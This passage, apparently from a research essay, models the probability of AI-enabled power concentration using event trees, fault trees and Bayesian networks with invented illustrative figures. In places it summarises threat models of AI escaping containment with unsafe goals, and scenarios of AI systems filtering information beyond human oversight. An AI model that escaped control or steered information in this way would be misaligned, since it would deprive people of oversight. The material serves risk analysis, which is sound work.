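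If access controls delay outsiders by a fixed time, outsiders fall further behind when AI progress is faster. The controls would therefore concentrate power most during an intelligence explosion, which is also when governments would be most eager to impose them.

The security case for controls is that better defenses won't be enough against every danger. Leicht and Phillips-Robins note that software companies may need only a few weeks' warning to fix flaws, while vaccines and stockpiles of protective equipment take much longer. Nobody can recall an open model once people have downloaded it. The Stimson argument is therefore stronger for hacking than for biological weapons.

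Leicht and Phillips-Robins also argue that planning ahead could prevent a more dangerous concentration of power. If civilian agencies can't evaluate a threatening model, politicians will turn to the military and intelligence agencies, which tend towards secrecy and central control. They recommend starting with voluntary reviews by CAISI, the Commerce Department's center for testing AI, and eventually passing legislation.

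While objecting to the June 12 order, Anthropic still supported giving the government legal power to block unsafe releases through a transparent process. Two days earlier, Amodei had called for mandatory outside testing for several risks, including automated AI research. Such testing could address a software explosion more directly than export controls, especially if it began before a model's release.

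So far, intervention has mostly moved power to the executive branch. Under the voluntary review, the developer and the government can be the only ones with a new model for up to 30 days. In late June, the administration decided which organizations could use Mythos 5. Neither arrangement gave Congress or the courts a role in deciding who got access.

NSPM-11 has a similar effect. Companies would find it harder to keep a hidden way of controlling military AI, which reduces the risk of a coup by a company. But the memorandum would also stop a supplier from switching off an AI system that a president was using illegally. It forbids unlawful surveillance and defines the chain of command in terms of lawful objectives, but it creates no rights enforceable in court. Its safeguards depend mainly on officials who answer to the president.

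Davidson argues on AXRP that a head of state who tries to remove checks on their power usually has to outmaneuver opponents. He gives the example of Venezuela, where opponents even managed to jail the head of state for a while. A leader with powerful AI would have a large strategic advantage if those opponents couldn't get anything similar.

Davidson's argument favors several regulated companies over a single state project. If the only frontier project belonged to the executive branch, legislators and judges could not get equally good AI elsewhere. This fits Forethought's finding that a single project raises the risk. But several companies help only if they can serve the president's opponents. If the executive branch controls access to every company's best model, several companies might provide no more protection than one.

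Controls can also shift power between countries. The June 12 order cut off allied governments that were using Mythos to find flaws in critical systems. Just Security points out that Washington had forced Anthropic to do to U.S. allies what NSPM-11 says no supplier should be able to do to the United States. This gives the United States more power in the short term over countries that rely on its AI, but those countries may later switch to Chinese models or build their own. That would reduce American control without necessarily making power less concentrated.

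### Separate estimates for companies and presidents

Government intervention can make a coup by a company less likely but a coup by a president more likely, so an estimator should judge the two risks separately. The effect also depends on who knows about the capability jump.

| Who is seeking power | The jump is public | Only the company knows about the jump |
|---|---|---|
| Company executives | Officials may restrict the company before it can use its lead | Officials have no reason to act, so the lead remains usable |
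| A president | Public alarm can justify taking control of the company's AI | The president gains nothing until the company or an informant reveals it |
| Company executives working with a president | The president can protect the company from restrictions | The executives can give the president access without telling Congress or the courts |

The events of 2026 justify a somewhat lower probability that a company acting alone could use a visible lead, but not a probability near zero, because the controls were brief and didn't restrict most internal use. The same events show how quickly the executive branch can gain control over access to a model without new legislation. An estimator who lowers the estimated risk from a company because of government intervention should therefore raise the estimate for a president somewhat.

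The negative-dependence argument is weakest when a company and a president work together, because the official who would order the intervention is part of the group seeking power. Protection would then have to come from people the president can't easily overrule, such as judges, legislators or state regulators, and they would need to know what the AI could do.

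## Calculating the fast route with a scenario tree

A scenario tree combines the links among the five factors, and the effect of government intervention, in one calculation. It begins with an uncertain event and has a branch for each possible outcome. Each branch then splits on the next event, and so on. A path through the whole tree is one possible future, such as one with an explosion, a fast takeoff and a large lead but neither secrecy nor automated enforcement.

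Safety engineers call this diagram an event tree. The Bureau of Reclamation's *Event Trees*, a chapter of a US dam-safety manual, explains how to build one. The probability on each branch is conditional on everything to its left. The branches at each split should cover every possibility without overlapping, so their probabilities add up to 100 percent. Multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the probability of that future, and adding the results for several paths gives the probability that one of those futures happens.

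One of the manual's examples is a dam that water erodes from the inside. The dam fails only if it has a flaw, erosion starts, the erosion continues, it progresses, intervention fails, and the dam then breaches. Anyone estimating the chance that erosion continues has to assume it has already started, as with Trump's later contests in Yudkowsky's example.

Events that influence others should generally go on the left, which keeps the tree small. In a tree for power concentration, a software explosion comes first, and government intervention comes last because officials react to the other events. Other orders can make the conditional probabilities harder to judge. For example, an estimator who started with automated enforcement would have to judge how likely a software explosion is given automated enforcement, which reverses cause and effect.

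### The five factors with a common cause

The earlier example gave each of five factors a 30 percent chance, for a joint probability of 0.24 percent if they were independent. The version below keeps each factor's overall probability at 30 percent but makes one of them, a software explosion, a common cause of the other four. The numbers are invented to show the method.

| Factor | Given an explosion | Without an explosion | Marginal probability |
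|---|---|---|---|
| Software explosion | – | – | 30% |
| Fast takeoff | 80% | 8.6% | 30% |
| Large capability lead | 60% | 17.1% | 30% |
| Secrecy | 60% | 17.1% | 30% |
| Automated enforcement | 40% | 25.7% | 30% |

An explosion raises the chance of a fast takeoff the most, since it would usually cause one directly. It raises the chance of automated enforcement the least, since the machines needed for enforcement take time to build.

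The figures for futures without an explosion follow from the others. Futures with an explosion contribute 30 percent × 80 percent, or 24 percentage points, to the 30 percent marginal probability of a fast takeoff. The remaining 6 points must come from the 70 percent of futures without an explosion, and 6 ÷ 70 is 8.6 percent. An estimator who finds 8.6 percent too low can't change it alone, because raising it to 20 percent, for instance, would raise the marginal probability to 38 percent.

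The path on which all five factors occur has a probability of:

0.3 × 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.035, or 3.5 percent

This is about 14 times the result if the factors were independent, although each factor alone is as likely as before. Adding the probabilities of the other paths that have the same number of factors gives the chance of that number occurring.

| Number of factors that occur | Independent | Explosion as common cause |
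|---|---|---|
| None | 16.8% | 32.6% |
| One | 36.0% | 28.4% |
| Two | 30.9% | 12.8% |
| Three | 13.2% | 11.9% |
| Four | 2.8% | 10.7% |
| All five | 0.2% | 3.5% |

The chance that none of the factors occurs nearly doubles, from 17 to 33 percent, because most futures have no explosion, and in those futures each of the other factors is less likely than its marginal probability suggests. The average number of factors that occur is still 1.5.

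The 10.7 percent probability of exactly four factors is the sum over five paths, each lacking a different factor. Nearly half of it (5.2 percentage points) comes from the path that lacks only automated enforcement. The path that lacks only an explosion contributes less than 0.05 percentage points, because the other four factors rarely coincide without one.

### Adding government intervention

Suppose that the group with the lead is a company. The government has a 60 percent chance of intervening if there is an explosion and a 20 percent chance if there isn't, and intervention stops the company half the time. These numbers are also invented. After an explosion, intervention stops the company with a probability of 0.6 × 0.5, or 30 percent, so the company succeeds on 70 percent of the all-five path:

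3.5 percent × 0.7 = 2.4 percent

The marginal probability of intervention is 32 percent. An estimator who used that figure on the all-five path would get 2.9 percent, which is too low because an explosion makes officials more likely to act. The 20 percent figure doesn't affect the result, since a future without an explosion can't have all five factors.

The 60 percent figure may be too high for this path, because secrecy is one of the five factors and officials can't respond to something they don't know about. If officials intervened in 40 percent of explosions with secrecy and 90 percent of those without it, the average would still be 60 percent, but the company's chance of success would be 2.8 percent instead of 2.4. The intervention branch therefore belongs to the right of the secrecy branch, with a probability that depends on whether the company has kept its secret.

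In the example, stopping the company doesn't necessarily prevent power concentration, because the government is another route to it. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, include failed intervention as one step in a sequence leading to catastrophe. They point out that blocking a necessary step reduces the risk from that path, but a claim about the overall risk also has to cover other routes and shared weaknesses.

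Intervention stops the company in about 1 percent of all futures. If the president gains the same unchecked power in all of these, the total risk remains 3.5 percent, because the president simply takes the company's place. If checks on the president survive in half of them, the total risk is 2.9 percent.

Intervention could also create a new danger. In another 30 percent of futures, the government intervenes and the company lacks at least one of the five factors. If a president used the new controls to escape all effective checks in only 2 percent of those futures, this would add 0.6 percentage points and bring the total back to about 3.5 percent, as high as with no intervention.

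### Relaxing the assumptions

The calculation assumes that once an explosion has happened, the other four factors are independent of one another. Earlier sections give reasons to doubt this. For example, a company with a large lead loses less by keeping its best model secret. Suppose that after an explosion, the chance of secrecy is 75 percent with a large lead and 37.5 percent without one, which keeps the overall chance of secrecy at 60 percent. The chance of all five factors, before intervention, then rises from 3.5 to 4.3 percent. If, in addition, the chance of a large lead is 70 percent with a fast takeoff and 20 percent without one, the chance of all five rises to 5 percent.

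A link in the other direction could cancel most of this increase. A robot army is hard to build in secret, so automated enforcement might have a 30 percent chance with secrecy and a 55 percent chance without it. Adding that link brings the result back to 3.8 percent. Without any assumption about how the four factors depend on one another after an explosion, the figures in the first table allow any result from zero to 12 percent.

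The example also treats all five factors as necessary. If any four were enough, the common cause would raise the chance of having enough factors from 3 percent under independence to 14 percent. If any three were enough, it would raise the chance from 16 to 26 percent. If any two were enough, it would lower the chance from 47 to 39 percent.

An estimator who knows which factor is unnecessary can remove it from the path. A coup that relied on human soldiers wouldn't need automated enforcement, so it would require only the other four factors, which occur together in 8.6 percent of futures.

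Finally, the calculation assumes that someone will use the opportunity and succeed. If the chance of this is only 30 percent when all five factors are present, the 3.5 percent falls to about 1 percent. Assuming success makes the estimate too high, while treating every factor as necessary makes it too low, so it is better to relax both assumptions together. Suppose the chance of power concentration is 30 percent with all five factors, 10 percent with four, 2 percent with three and zero with fewer.

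| Number of factors | Chance of that number | Chance of power concentration given that number | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 11.9% | 2% | 0.2% |
| Four | 10.7% | 10% | 1.1% |
| All five | 3.5% | 30% | 1.0% |
| Total | | | 2.3% |

More than half of the risk now comes from futures that lack at least one factor. The total of 2.3 percent is about four times the 0.6 percent expected under independence. The ratio is 14 when all five factors are required, because having all five is more sensitive to dependence than having exactly four. Intervention would reduce the total to 1.6 percent if it never moved power to the state. These totals exclude power that concentrates through gradual change.

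### Working backward with a fault tree

An event tree runs forward from a first event to its possible outcomes. A fault tree starts with the outcome and works backward to its causes. It connects them with AND gates, where every cause must be present, and OR gates, where any one is enough. If power concentration needs all five factors, they meet at a single AND gate. If any four are enough, the five combinations of four meet at an OR gate.

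Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, explain that analysts typically use event trees and fault trees together. The event tree follows the sequence of events, and a fault tree estimates the chance that each safeguard fails. In the five-factor example, a fault tree could replace the bare assumption that intervention fails half the time. Officials might act too late, restrict only the company's customers, lift the restrictions too soon or lack the means to enforce them. Any one of these would make the intervention fail, and if each independently had a 16 percent chance, at least one would occur about half the time.

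*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces large-scale use of both kinds of tree to the 1975 Reactor Safety Study, which estimated the chance of catastrophic nuclear accidents. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2016) applies fault trees to a catastrophe caused by an AI that takes control from humanity, rather than by a small group of people.

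The Barrett and Baum model requires six conditions to hold: superintelligence is achievable through self-improvement, people build an AI that can start the process, containment fails, people fail to give the AI safe goals, the AI does not develop safe goals by itself, and nothing deters it. Smaller trees break down some of these conditions, and the diagrams mark where interventions such as research review boards could help.

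The six conditions aren't independent. A rapid takeoff leaves people no time to contain the AI or to correct its goals as it improves. Takeoff speed is therefore a common cause of two conditions in different parts of the tree.

Barrett and Baum didn't assign probabilities, because they considered many of them too uncertain. They were also unsure of the logic in some places, so they drew gates labeled "AND/OR?". For example, they didn't know whether safety required measures both before and during takeoff, or whether either would be enough. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each kind of measure independently has a 30 percent chance of failing. The chance of catastrophe is 9 percent if it requires both to fail, and 51 percent if either failure is enough. Better estimates of the two 30 percent figures wouldn't show which gate is right.

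Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy (2017) added numbers in a follow-up, *Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement About Artificial Superintelligence*, and found that differences in expert judgment could greatly affect the estimated risk.

### How much detail a tree can hold

A tree with five yes-or-no events has 32 paths and needs 31 probabilities if every branch gets its own. The five-factor example needs only nine because it assumes that the last four factors depend only on the explosion. With ten factors, a full tree has 1,024 paths and needs 1,023 probabilities, while a tree with one common cause needs 19. If each of the five factors could occur early, late or never, the five-factor tree would have 243 paths instead of 32.

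Ordinary details can quickly add branches to a scenario tree. The Bureau of Reclamation's *Operational Risks* (2019) describes a flood-warning system below a remote dam. The team estimated an 80 percent chance that the system would detect a dam failure and a 90 percent chance that operators would then order an evacuation. The chance of reaching everyone depended on the season and was only 50 percent when the campgrounds were open, so the team needed separate branches for the camping season and the rest of the year, each split into day and night. Overall, the chance that the system would work fully was a little over 50 percent. For equipment whose parts interact in complex ways, the manual recommends a fault tree, because an event tree can become "an unmanageable expanding array of branches".

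Recent guidance on AI risk also recommends limiting the number of steps. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, split a step until an expert can estimate each part. They stop if further splitting would introduce more error than an overall judgment, for example by leaving out ways of completing the step that the expert had implicitly considered. They also exclude steps that merely help an attacker and steps that would fail for the same reason as an earlier one. The dam-safety manual warns against letting the estimated risk fall just because someone has added more branches.

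When two routes share a step, Murray and colleagues advise calculating that step once instead of combining the routes as if they were independent. Suppose a coup by a company and a coup by a president both require an explosion, which has a 30 percent chance. If the explosion happens, each coup independently has a 50 percent chance. The chance of at least one coup is then 22.5 percent. An estimator who gave each route a total of 15 percent and treated the two as independent would get 28 percent, because that calculation includes impossible cases in which the explosion happens for one route but not the other.

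Even the careful model by Murray and colleagues leaves out the link between an attack's chance of success and the number of people who attempt it, although they expect more people to try when success is likely. The same link complicated Davidson's 10 percent estimate.

Jackson and colleagues drew on a workshop with 22 experts and found no consensus on which kind of diagram suits which AI risk. They report that most current models assume that parameters are independent, though modelers can rarely justify this. Five parameters form 10 pairs that could be correlated, and ten form 45. Estimating these correlations from sparse data could add more uncertainty than it removes, and a very detailed model can give a false sense of accuracy.

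Trees also handle feedback poorly. A lead can speed up research, which enlarges the lead, but a path through a tree never returns to an earlier event. An estimator can approximate the feedback by adding branches for successive periods, such as a small lead in 2030 and a large one in 2032, but this makes the tree much bigger.

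## Adding the gradual routes

The scenario tree covers only power that a group gains through a sudden AI advantage. Power could also concentrate over a decade or more, without an intelligence explosion or a coup. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that most people could lose their influence over the economy, the state and culture even if AI improves steadily and nobody plots to take power.

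They think these systems serve people reasonably well partly because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting or boycotting a company, and partly because the systems depend on people's work, taxes and spending. AI could remove much of that dependence. Deliberate steering would then become weaker too, because workers can't put pressure on an employer by striking if it doesn't need them.

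### Labor, wealth, law and information

Labor has received around 60 percent of US GDP for more than a century. If AI can do a job better or more cheaply, companies that still employ people to do it lose business to companies that use AI. People also have less reason to train for work they expect AI to take over, which makes them easier to replace.

Pay could rise while this happens. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026) presents a model of European public finances in which automation raises output and wages but reduces labor's share of income. Workers would matter less to the economy, but they might see little reason to object because they would be richer. The falling share also worsens government deficits, because most European countries tax labor more heavily than capital. Governments would then have a reason to tax AI profits instead.

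That could change whom the government answers to. According to Kulveit and colleagues, the need for educated workers and motivated soldiers gave states a reason to fund schools and extend political rights. Governments that live on oil revenue depend less on their citizens, and a government that lived on AI revenue might be similar. *Position* (2026), which proposes a tax on AI tokens, urges governments to pass it before they lose their incentive to look after citizens. But Kulveit and colleagues point out that a government that hands out AI wealth gains leverage over the people who live on it.

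Wealth could also buy more influence than it does now. In an interview with Qureshi for 80,000 Hours, Hadshar explains that a billionaire can't easily turn money into work today because people have particular skills, refuse some tasks and are hard to coordinate in large numbers. With enough chips, a rich person could run more copies of an AI system and use the copies' work to gain more money and influence. 80,000 Hours imagines lobbying campaigns tailored to each member of Congress, with offers of money and AI help for reelection.

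Elected leaders could use AI to remove checks on their power. *AI-Enabled Coups*, as quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), suggests that exclusive access to advanced AI would help a leader plan political strategy, produce propaganda and find legal weaknesses in constitutional safeguards. The leader could exploit these weaknesses one at a time, so that no single step looked like the end of democracy.

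People might not notice if AI also shaped what they knew. Hadshar expects events to move so fast that people will need AI to filter information. Biased filters would matter most for groups such as journalists and judges, whose job is to hold powerful people to account.

### Who ends up with the power

Gradual disempowerment differs from power concentration because the influence people lose might not pass to a small group. Kulveit and colleagues worry that much of it would pass to AI systems whose work is too fast and complex for anyone to oversee.

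Davidson doubts this in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). If people no longer earn wages, income goes to the people who own capital, and they can have AI invest for them. If AI does what its owners want, heads of state and AI companies will have truthful advisers to warn them before they lose control. On that assumption, Davidson guesses that a future in which everyone loses power is a tenth as likely as extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

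Kulveit replied in the post's comments that those who hold formal power may not keep real power. For example, Britain's tax authority collects revenue in the king's name, but the king has little say over it. Another commenter objected that British kings lost their power largely through rebellions and the threat of more, rather than through a quiet, gradual shift.

If Davidson is right, most gradual disempowerment would count as power concentration. Suppose, with invented numbers, that most people gradually lose power in 10 percent of futures without an explosion, and that a small group gains it in four-fifths of those. Power would then gradually concentrate in 8 percent of futures without an explosion.

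The probability of the gradual route also depends on how large a group the definition allows. Davidson expects gradual change to favor a relatively small number of capital owners, executives and officials, but expects coups to concentrate power further. A definition that allows no more than 20 people would exclude several thousand rich shareholders, so it might lower the probability of the gradual route from 8 percent to 1 percent.

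### When one route replaces another

Slow AI progress makes the fast route less likely but gives the gradual routes more time, so the fast and gradual routes are substitutes. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* treats gradual disempowerment as the baseline "if nothing more dramatic goes wrong first".

Causes of death compete in a similar way. Someone saved from cancer will still die of something else, perhaps only a few years later. According to *Analysis of Sex, Age and Disease Factors Contributing to Prolonged Life Expectancy*, eliminating all cancer deaths in Japan in 1995 would have added only 3.84 years to men's life expectancy at birth and 2.76 years to women's, and eliminating any other cause of death would not have added more.

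In the same way, a world that avoids an explosion remains exposed to gradual concentration. If the gradual route had a constant 0.42 percent chance of happening each year (an invented figure), the total chance would be about 8 percent over 20 years but only about 2 percent over five. An explosion could shorten the time available for gradual concentration if, within five years, it led to either a successful seizure of power or strong new checks.

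But a fall in deaths from one cause doesn't always raise deaths from another. *The Relationship Between Cancer and Tuberculosis Mortality Rates* (Campbell, 1961) describes a pattern that an Australian government statistician reported in 1902. In some age groups, rising cancer deaths had almost exactly offset falling tuberculosis deaths, but the balance didn't last.

Different causes of death can also share a cause. *Long-term survival of cancer patients compared to heart failure and stroke* notes that studies of competing risks usually assume independence. But smoking contributes to cancer, heart disease and stroke, so a fall in smoking reduces all three. Weak oversight of AI companies could likewise make both a sudden seizure of power and a slow capture of government more likely. Better oversight would reduce both risks, while slower AI progress alone might reduce one and increase the other.

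### Whether slow change gives institutions time to adapt

Davidson thinks people can mostly deal with gradual risks as these emerge, because by then they will understand the problem better and can use powerful AI to help solve it. By contrast, a coup may become apparent only when it is too late to stop.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* explains that pace matters because faster technology doesn't speed up human thought or institutional schedules. A tenfold acceleration would be like a century of normal technological change in which everyone was awake for only one hour and forty minutes a day. Slower progress gives voters, courts and legislatures more time to think. They would also still be able to act, since *How to Count AIs* (2026) predicts that people will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI.

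In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticizes gradual scenarios for showing a society that slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that makes each loss of influence worse, but Jedlička thinks they neglect feedback that would slow the process, such as political movements against AI. The expectation of advanced AI could cause social upheaval before the technology arrives. The upheaval might stop power from concentrating, but it might also give a government an excuse to take emergency powers.

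Adaptation works only if people notice the problem while they can still fix it. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that people may not detect subtle losses of control until they have already given up authority. The early stages may look like success. In a scenario from 80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment*, companies and politicians who adopt AI beat those who don't. Later, a corporate board overrules its AI and the share price plummets, because the AI had the better strategy. Hadshar adds that huge returns on capital could make many of today's elites richer and so less willing to resist.

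Some parts of the process would be easier to detect than others. Governments already publish labor's share of income, but nobody publishes a measure of how much AI advice favors the company that built it. An estimator who thinks the gradual route depends mainly on falling wages has more reason to expect a timely response than one who thinks it depends on control of information.

### When slow erosion prepares a sudden seizure

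Progress along one route can also make the other more likely to succeed. A public without economic leverage would be less able to resist a power grab, and 80,000 Hours thinks a power grab could be the final step after power had already become very concentrated.

In the scenario tree, the company succeeds in 2.4 percent of all futures, or 8.1 percent of those with an explosion. Suppose this 8.1 percent is an average, and the fast route has a 15 percent chance of success if checks on power have badly eroded before the explosion and a 5 percent chance if they haven't. The chance of erosion is then 31 percent.

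Now suppose the explosion comes ten years later. If the chance of erosion has risen to 60 percent by then, the chance of the fast route is 11 percent. If institutions have used the time to adapt and the chance of erosion has fallen to 10 percent, the chance of the fast route is 6 percent. Delay lowers the risk in this example only if checks on power get stronger in the meantime.

A sudden advantage can also lead to a slow concentration of power. In a fictional scenario from 80,000 Hours, an AI company has an intelligence explosion in 2029, and the US government puts all American AI development under a single council. The company uses its early lead to secure three of the council's nine seats. Over the next few years, the company's AI systems draft most of the council's proposals and filter the information that members receive. By 2035, the company's executives could seize control openly but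 don't need to.

### The total for both routes

The table extends the example with invented probabilities for a gradual route. The gradual route's probability after an explosion covers only futures in which the fast route fails, so it can be added to the fast route's probability.

| | Chance | Fast route | Gradual route | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explosion | 30% | 8.1% | 2% | 10.1% |
| No explosion | 70% | 0% | 8% | 8% |
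| All futures | 100% | 2.4% | 6.2% | 8.6% |

The fast route has no chance without an explosion because this version of the example requires all five factors. The total is:

0.3 × 10.1 percent + 0.7 × 8 percent = 8.6 percent

Learning that an explosion will happen raises the total risk only from 8.6 to 10.1 percent, and learning that it won't lowers the total only to 8 percent. The news has a much larger effect on which route is likely. The fast route accounts for four-fifths of the risk if there is an explosion, and the gradual routes account for all of it if there isn't. Learning that an explosion will happen would therefore be a reason to concentrate on safeguards against sudden seizures, even though the total risk would barely change.

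In this example, making an explosion safer leaves less total risk than preventing one. If prevention simply moved the world into the "no explosion" row, the risk would be 8 percent. If safeguards instead blocked the fast route whenever an explosion happened, and left the gradual route's chances the same, the total would be about 6.3 percent. The total is higher with prevention because it gives the gradual route more time.

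The conclusion reverses if the chance of the gradual route without an explosion is 1 percent instead of 8 percent. The total risk then falls to 3.7 percent. Learning that an explosion will happen nearly triples it, to 10.1 percent. Learning that one won't happen lowers it to 1 percent, so preventing an explosion would remove almost three-quarters of the risk.

An explosion makes no difference to the estimated risk of power concentration if the gradual route has a 10.1 percent probability without one. If that probability were higher, learning that an explosion was coming would lower the estimated risk.

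The 2 percent figure is also open to doubt. An explosion could speed up the replacement of workers, and the 80,000 Hours scenario describes how executives might gain control gradually after one. If the gradual route had an 8 percent chance of succeeding when the fast route failed, the risk after an explosion would be about 15 percent, and the total risk about 10 percent. An explosion would then nearly double the risk, even if the risk without one is 8 percent.

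Expert surveys can't yet settle these numbers. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 risks over several rounds, letting them see others' reasoning and revise their answers. Those who rated power centralization gave it an average 18 percent chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030, or 11 percent with pragmatic efforts to reduce the risk. But this category included the unfair distribution of AI's benefits, and a financial loss above $100 billion could count as catastrophic. The survey also didn't separate fast routes from gradual ones.

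### Counting each future once

The gradual routes overlap heavily. Hadshar describes a single future in which America still holds elections, but companies control information, wealth buys influence and citizens live on handouts. Suppose that 80 of every 1,000 futures without an explosion end in gradual power concentration, and that 40 of these involve one route and 40 involve two. An estimator who adds the routes' separate probabilities counts the two-route futures twice and gets 12 percent instead of 8. A long list of routes also invites the reverse multiple-stage fallacy, since a small overestimate for each route can produce a large total.

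Survey categories can overlap too. With pragmatic mitigations, the experts put the chance of catastrophic harm from power centralization at 11 percent, and from inequality and unemployment also at 11 percent. Adding these figures would double-count any future in which mass unemployment helped a small group take power. Saeri and colleagues warn that catastrophic outcomes are probably correlated and say they didn't assess the joint probability.

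Adding the probabilities of the fast and gradual routes can overestimate the total risk. *A survival guide for drug survival studies in dermatology* describes a similar error in a common statistical method, which overestimates the chance that patients will stop a treatment for one reason because it treats those who have already stopped for another reason as if they could still stop for the first. An estimator makes the same mistake by estimating each route's probability as if the other route didn't exist and then adding the two. The error is small when both probabilities are small, but probabilities of 60 and 50 percent would add up to an impossible 110 percent.

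In the scenario tree, the route in which a president uses emergency controls over AI to escape all effective checks adds 0.6 percentage points to the risk. If the gradual figure already includes elected leaders who dismantle checks in this way, the estimator shouldn't add those points again. The estimator can avoid double counting by assigning each future to the route that removes the last effective check. A coup after ten years of erosion would then count as fast, and a president who used emergency powers to weaken the courts year by year would count as gradual.

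## Using Bayesian networks and copulas

A Bayesian network can hold the same probabilities as a scenario tree and is easier to revise when news arrives. If one company pulled far ahead of its rivals, an estimator would want to know how much more likely secrecy and automated enforcement had become, and whether a software explosion was already under way. The tree doesn't answer this directly because it runs from the explosion to the lead, whereas the network lets the estimator reason in both directions.

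### How a network divides up the joint probability

In a Bayesian network, each variable is a node, and arrows run from causes to their direct effects. The probabilities at each node depend only on the nodes with arrows into it. In the five-factor example, the software explosion (E) has arrows to fast takeoff (T), large lead (L), secrecy (S) and automated enforcement (A), and there are no other arrows. The chain rule would make each factor conditional on all the earlier ones. The network drops every condition that has no arrow:

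P(E, T, L, S, A) = P(E) × P(T|E) × P(L|E) × P(S|E) × P(A|E)

Because of the network's factorization, the example needs only nine numbers instead of 31: one for the explosion and two for each of the other factors.

The network needs fewer numbers than a full joint distribution because it leaves out some arrows, and each missing arrow is an assumption. Without an arrow between the lead and secrecy, someone who already knows whether an explosion has happened can learn nothing more about secrecy from the lead. That is doubtful, since a large lead reduces the downsides of secrecy. Adding the arrow would bring the total to 11 numbers. A yes-or-no node with k direct causes needs 2^k numbers, so a node with five causes would need 32 alone.

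### Updating on evidence

Suppose the estimator learns that a large lead exists. In the example, with its invented numbers, the chance of an explosion doubles:

P(E|L) = P(E) × P(L|E) ÷ P(L) = 0.3 × 0.6 ÷ 0.3 = 60 percent

The probabilities of the other factors follow from the new probability of an explosion. Secrecy has a 60 percent chance with an explosion and a 17.1 percent chance without one, so its new probability is 0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × 17.1, or 43 percent. The same calculation raises the probability of automated enforcement only from 30 to 34 percent, because an explosion affects it least. The chance of all five factors rises from 3.5 to 11.5 percent. If the estimator then learns that there is secrecy as well, the chance of an explosion rises to 84 percent.

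In this network, an explosion makes both secrecy and enforcement more likely. The lead causes neither, but it is evidence of an explosion. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes this use of a network as reasoning from effects to causes.

New evidence can also undo an earlier update. In a separate invented example, a large lead can come from a software explosion or from a chip shortage that hits only the leader's rivals. The two are independent, each with a 30 percent chance. The chance of a lead is 80 percent if either or both happen and 10 percent if neither does. Seeing a lead raises the chance of an explosion from 30 to 53 percent. Learning that the shortage happened then brings it back to 30 percent, because the shortage already accounts for the lead.

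### Observing a factor and forcing it

Suppose a government creates the lead deliberately, perhaps by merging the top companies into one project, and that this changes nothing else directly. The lead is no longer evidence of an explosion, because the government would have created it with or without one. To calculate the effect, the estimator deletes the arrow into the lead, sets the lead to "yes" and leaves the rest of the network unchanged. The chance of an explosion stays at 30 percent, and so do the chances of secrecy and enforcement. The chance of all five factors is 5.8 percent, half what it is when someone merely observes a lead.

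Judea Pearl, who formalized Bayesian networks, also developed do-calculus, a set of rules for predicting the effects of interventions. Jackson and colleagues list do-calculus among the tools that AI risk modeling can use.

The result depends on which way the arrow points. If leads cause explosions instead, an estimator can reverse the arrow between them and choose the numbers so that every combination of factors keeps the same probability. Forcing a lead then has a very different effect, even though observing one has the same effect as before.

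| Situation | Explosion | Secrecy | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| No news | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Someone observes a large lead | 60% | 43% | 34% |
| Policy creates a large lead, and explosions cause leads | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Policy creates a large lead, and leads cause explosions | 60% | 43% | 34% |

To tell which of the last two rows is right, the estimator needs an argument about causes or a case in which someone deliberately changed one factor. Records of which factors tend to occur together cannot show this.

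The distinction also matters for policies meant to reduce risk. In the example, observing that no large lead exists lowers the estimated chance of an explosion to 17 percent. But if explosions cause leads, a policy that holds the leader back to its rivals' level without slowing research leaves the chance of an explosion at 30 percent. An estimator who used the 17 percent figure would credit the policy with a benefit it doesn't have. Preventing an explosion would lower the probabilities of the other four factors as much as learning that none will happen, because nothing in the network causes explosions.

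### Networks in existing AI risk models

In 2021 and 2022, the Modeling Transformative AI Risks project (MTAIR) mapped the main hypotheses in the debate over catastrophic AI risk and the links between them. More recent models have focused on cyberattacks, where there is more evidence.

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* proposes using networks to judge when AI has made cyberattacks intolerably dangerous, and illustrates the idea with phishing (tricking people into giving up passwords or money). One node, the increase in phishing caused by AI, has four possible levels, whose probabilities may depend on which AI tools attackers can get and how well current detection works. The paper notes that researchers have already used networks for rare accidents such as ship collisions, and for chain reactions in industrial plants, where past cases are scarce. It also warns that a network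 goes out of date unless someone keeps supplying new evidence and reviews the arrows as well as the numbers.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents models with numerical estimates for nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. Each model calculates the expected damage per year by multiplying the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage if it does. The chance of success is the product of the chances of completing each step, such as getting into a network and moving through it.

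The root of each network is the hardest task that AI can complete on a test of hacking skill. This score affects the other estimates, so AI capability is a common cause of success at many steps, much as the software explosion is in the five-factor example. The model also uses experts' estimates of the chance of each step given success at the one before. Multiplying these estimates gives the correct result if experts take success at one step to mean that all the earlier steps succeeded too. If they consider only the previous step, they will make the mistake that Yudkowsky suspected in Silver's forecast of Trump's nomination.

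The networks can't do everything shown above, because they contain the probabilities along the path to a successful attack but not the probabilities of later steps when an earlier one fails. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that nobody could use them to calculate the chance of success at one step given success at any other. Scenario trees with AI capability at the root have the same limitation.

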